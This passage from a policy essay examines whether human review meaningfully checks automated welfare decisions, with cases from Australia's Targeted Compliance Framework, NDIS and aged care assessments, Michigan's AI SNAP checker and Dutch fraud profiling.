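Australia has already had another failure of human review, in the Targeted Compliance Framework. Under this framework, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) can suspend or cancel the benefits of people who miss appointments or other compulsory activities. A 2022 law allowed officials to keep paying someone who had no reasonable excuse, and required them to consider doing so. DEWR did not implement the change.

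According to Shepparton News, the Ombudsman found that 964 people unlawfully lost their payments between April 2022 and July 2024. An officer recorded a failure, and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. The decision-makers had legal authority not to cancel, but neither the software nor their working practice included a step for considering this. Information Age quotes the Ombudsman's finding that they "did not embark upon that discretionary consideration".

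The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* notes that another 45 people received fully automated cancellations under a different provision. Outside lawyers had alerted DEWR to the discretion problem in September 2023, but it took another 10 months to pause the cancellations, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. The unlawful cancellations began a few months before the royal commission opened and continued for a year after it reported.

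On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed two kinds of penalty: suspending payments when people refuse suitable work, and cancelling them when people do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. The 45 automated cancellations had been made under the second provision.

DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, argued in August for resuming penalties on the grounds that the department has a responsibility to operate the system as parliament enacted it (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). He made the restart conditional on system tests, IT changes and better guidance for decision-makers. DEWR does not expect to resume the remaining penalties until early 2027. It is also inviting people to claim compensation for wrongful cancellations.

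The dispute is partly about whether a person decides each cancellation. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promised that human decision-makers would consider a person's circumstances before any reduction or cancellation for these failures. In August 2026 Duggan discussed "enhanced human decision making" only for the penalties that remain paused, and promised human involvement "in key parts" of the process. He did not say whether a person would decide each resumed cancellation.

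The Antipoverty Centre asserts in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) that payments can again stop without human oversight. The centre belongs to an advisory group of welfare organisations that unanimously opposed the restart. Brookes reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (2026) that advocates complain the government has not shown how it fixed the earlier unlawful decisions.

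Cancelling a payment after four weeks without contact is a default decision, much like Robodebt's treatment of people who did not answer its letter. DEWR can fairly reply that many people stop making contact because they have found a job and no longer need the benefit. Others may be ill, homeless or living at a new address, and a computer cannot distinguish between these groups if its only information is that they have not reconnected.

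Having a person look at each case would not be especially expensive. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says there were more than 80,000 cancellations under these rules in a single year before the pause. Spending half an hour on each would take 40,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 27 officers at 1,500 hours each. Officers could use the time to phone the person and check for signs of illness or homelessness.

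In *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Ombudsman also asked DEWR to monitor trends in decisions by the outside companies that run employment services. The trends could show that one company penalises people far more readily than others, but DEWR would still have to examine individual cases to find out which decisions were wrong.

In the same 2022 law, Parliament had required DEWR to adopt a wider set of safeguards for its technology. The draft safeguards in DEWR's *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines* cover fairness, human rights, bias and transparency. DEWR consulted the public on them in September 2026 and aims to bring them into force in 2027, so the cancellations resumed before the safeguards were in force.

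### Disability and aged care assessments

In some newer Australian systems, an assessor meets the applicant and enters answers about their needs, but a program calculates the support package and the assessor cannot change the result. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) describes one such system in aged care and a similar one that the government expects to introduce in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support.

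According to Chaney, anyone who reviews the result can only assess the person again and put the new answers into the same program. In the NDIS, even the tribunal that hears appeals would only be able to order another assessment. A first review could take up to 90 days.

A person with a rare condition may have dangerous seizures at night. If the questionnaire does not ask about night-time supervision, a second assessor will enter much the same answers and the person will get much the same package. Repeating the assessment can correct a typing error or a poor interview, but it cannot add a missing question. The assessor has the information and perhaps the time for meaningful review, but has no authority to act on what they know.

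The government has a serious argument for limiting assessors' discretion. An independent review of the NDIS in 2023 criticised inconsistent decisions about people's support, and a fixed calculation can give similar packages to people with similar needs. If assessors could change any result, people with persistent families might get more support than equally disabled people with nobody to argue for them. Chaney herself accepts that the tools may improve consistency and efficiency, and that they may use fixed rules instead of AI.

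Weisenberger (2026) reports in *Robodebt encore?* that an NDIS bill passed in August 2026 amid denials about automation. Even if a person conducts every interview and formally approves every plan, the applicant still needs to know whether anyone can change the amount.

Aged care is an early sign of how this can go wrong. On 26 October 2026, the day the job-seeker penalties returned, the Ombudsman found that the aged care department had administered its assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not replace an automated result even when they thought it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances.

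Chaney complains that this remedy covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". The government could keep most of the consistency it wants by letting assessors override results if they give written reasons, and publishing how often they do so. If assessors repeatedly gave the same reason, that would show which question the tool was missing.

### Michigan's AI case reader

Michigan's health department now uses AI to check applications for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told a state Senate committee in March 2026 that staff could manually review only a small number of cases. The tool could eventually scan every case before the state pays and direct staff to those most likely to contain a payment error, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

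The department says its eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision and use the tool only to flag discrepancies. Catching a mistake before payment can also spare the family a debt to the state. Under MiDAS, by contrast, Michigan often pursued people long after it had paid them.

Michigan has a strong financial reason to find errors. From October 2027, a 2025 federal law will make states with error rates of 6 per cent or more pay between 5 and 15 per cent of the cost of benefits. But wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count towards the error rate, so an official who is unsure about a family's income avoids raising the state's rate by refusing them, even if they qualify.

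Gilman, the law professor who studied all three earlier schemes, asked how thoroughly the department had tested the tool. She also warned that because fraud is rare, it is hard to detect without accusing many honest people. For example, if 1,000 of 100,000 applicants were committing fraud, a tool that flagged 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else would flag 900 dishonest applicants and 4,950 honest ones. About 85 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

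The department mainly describes the tool as a way to find payment errors, which are much more common than fraud and often innocent. Knezek blurred this distinction when he told the committee that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud". An official may start with suspicion if a case is flagged as possible fraud rather than as a possible typing error, which may only lead them to ask for a payslip.

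Gilman wants human reviewers who understand the tool's limits and do not defer to it. The department has told reporters who is responsible for decisions, but that statement does not show how long staff spend reviewing a flag or how often they reject one. The department could answer much of the criticism by re-examining a random sample of cases, including refused applications, and publishing the results.

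### The Dutch call to stop fraud profiling

In May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling. This goes further than Article 22 or the AI Act, because human review of the selected cases would no longer make such profiling acceptable.

A second Dutch scandal supports the proposal. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile for years to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Inspectors visited addresses and officials made the decisions, but DUO disproportionately selected students with a migration background. The government apologised in 2024 and later promised to repay about 10,000 students.

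As with the selected childcare applications, people reviewed these cases after they were flagged. An inspector who found a student living at the right address could clear that student, but could not see the equally suspicious students whom nobody had visited.

The agencies argue that they cannot check everybody. Suppose that 5 per cent of all applications contain a serious error, compared with 20 per cent of those a model selects. Officials who check 1,000 applications would find about 200 errors with the model and 50 with random selection. They would bother 800 people with correct applications instead of 950. Stopping all profiling would mean missing more errors or hiring many more staff.

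But an agency can claim this benefit only if it has compared the model with random checks and measured errors separately for different groups. A model trained on past investigations may send officials back to the people they investigated before. Random checks avoid this and spread the inconvenience more evenly.

A halt in 2013 would have stopped Toeslagen from giving applicants without Dutch nationality higher scores. It would probably have done less to reduce the total number of victims, since neither the CAF investigations nor the "all or nothing" rule depended on the model.
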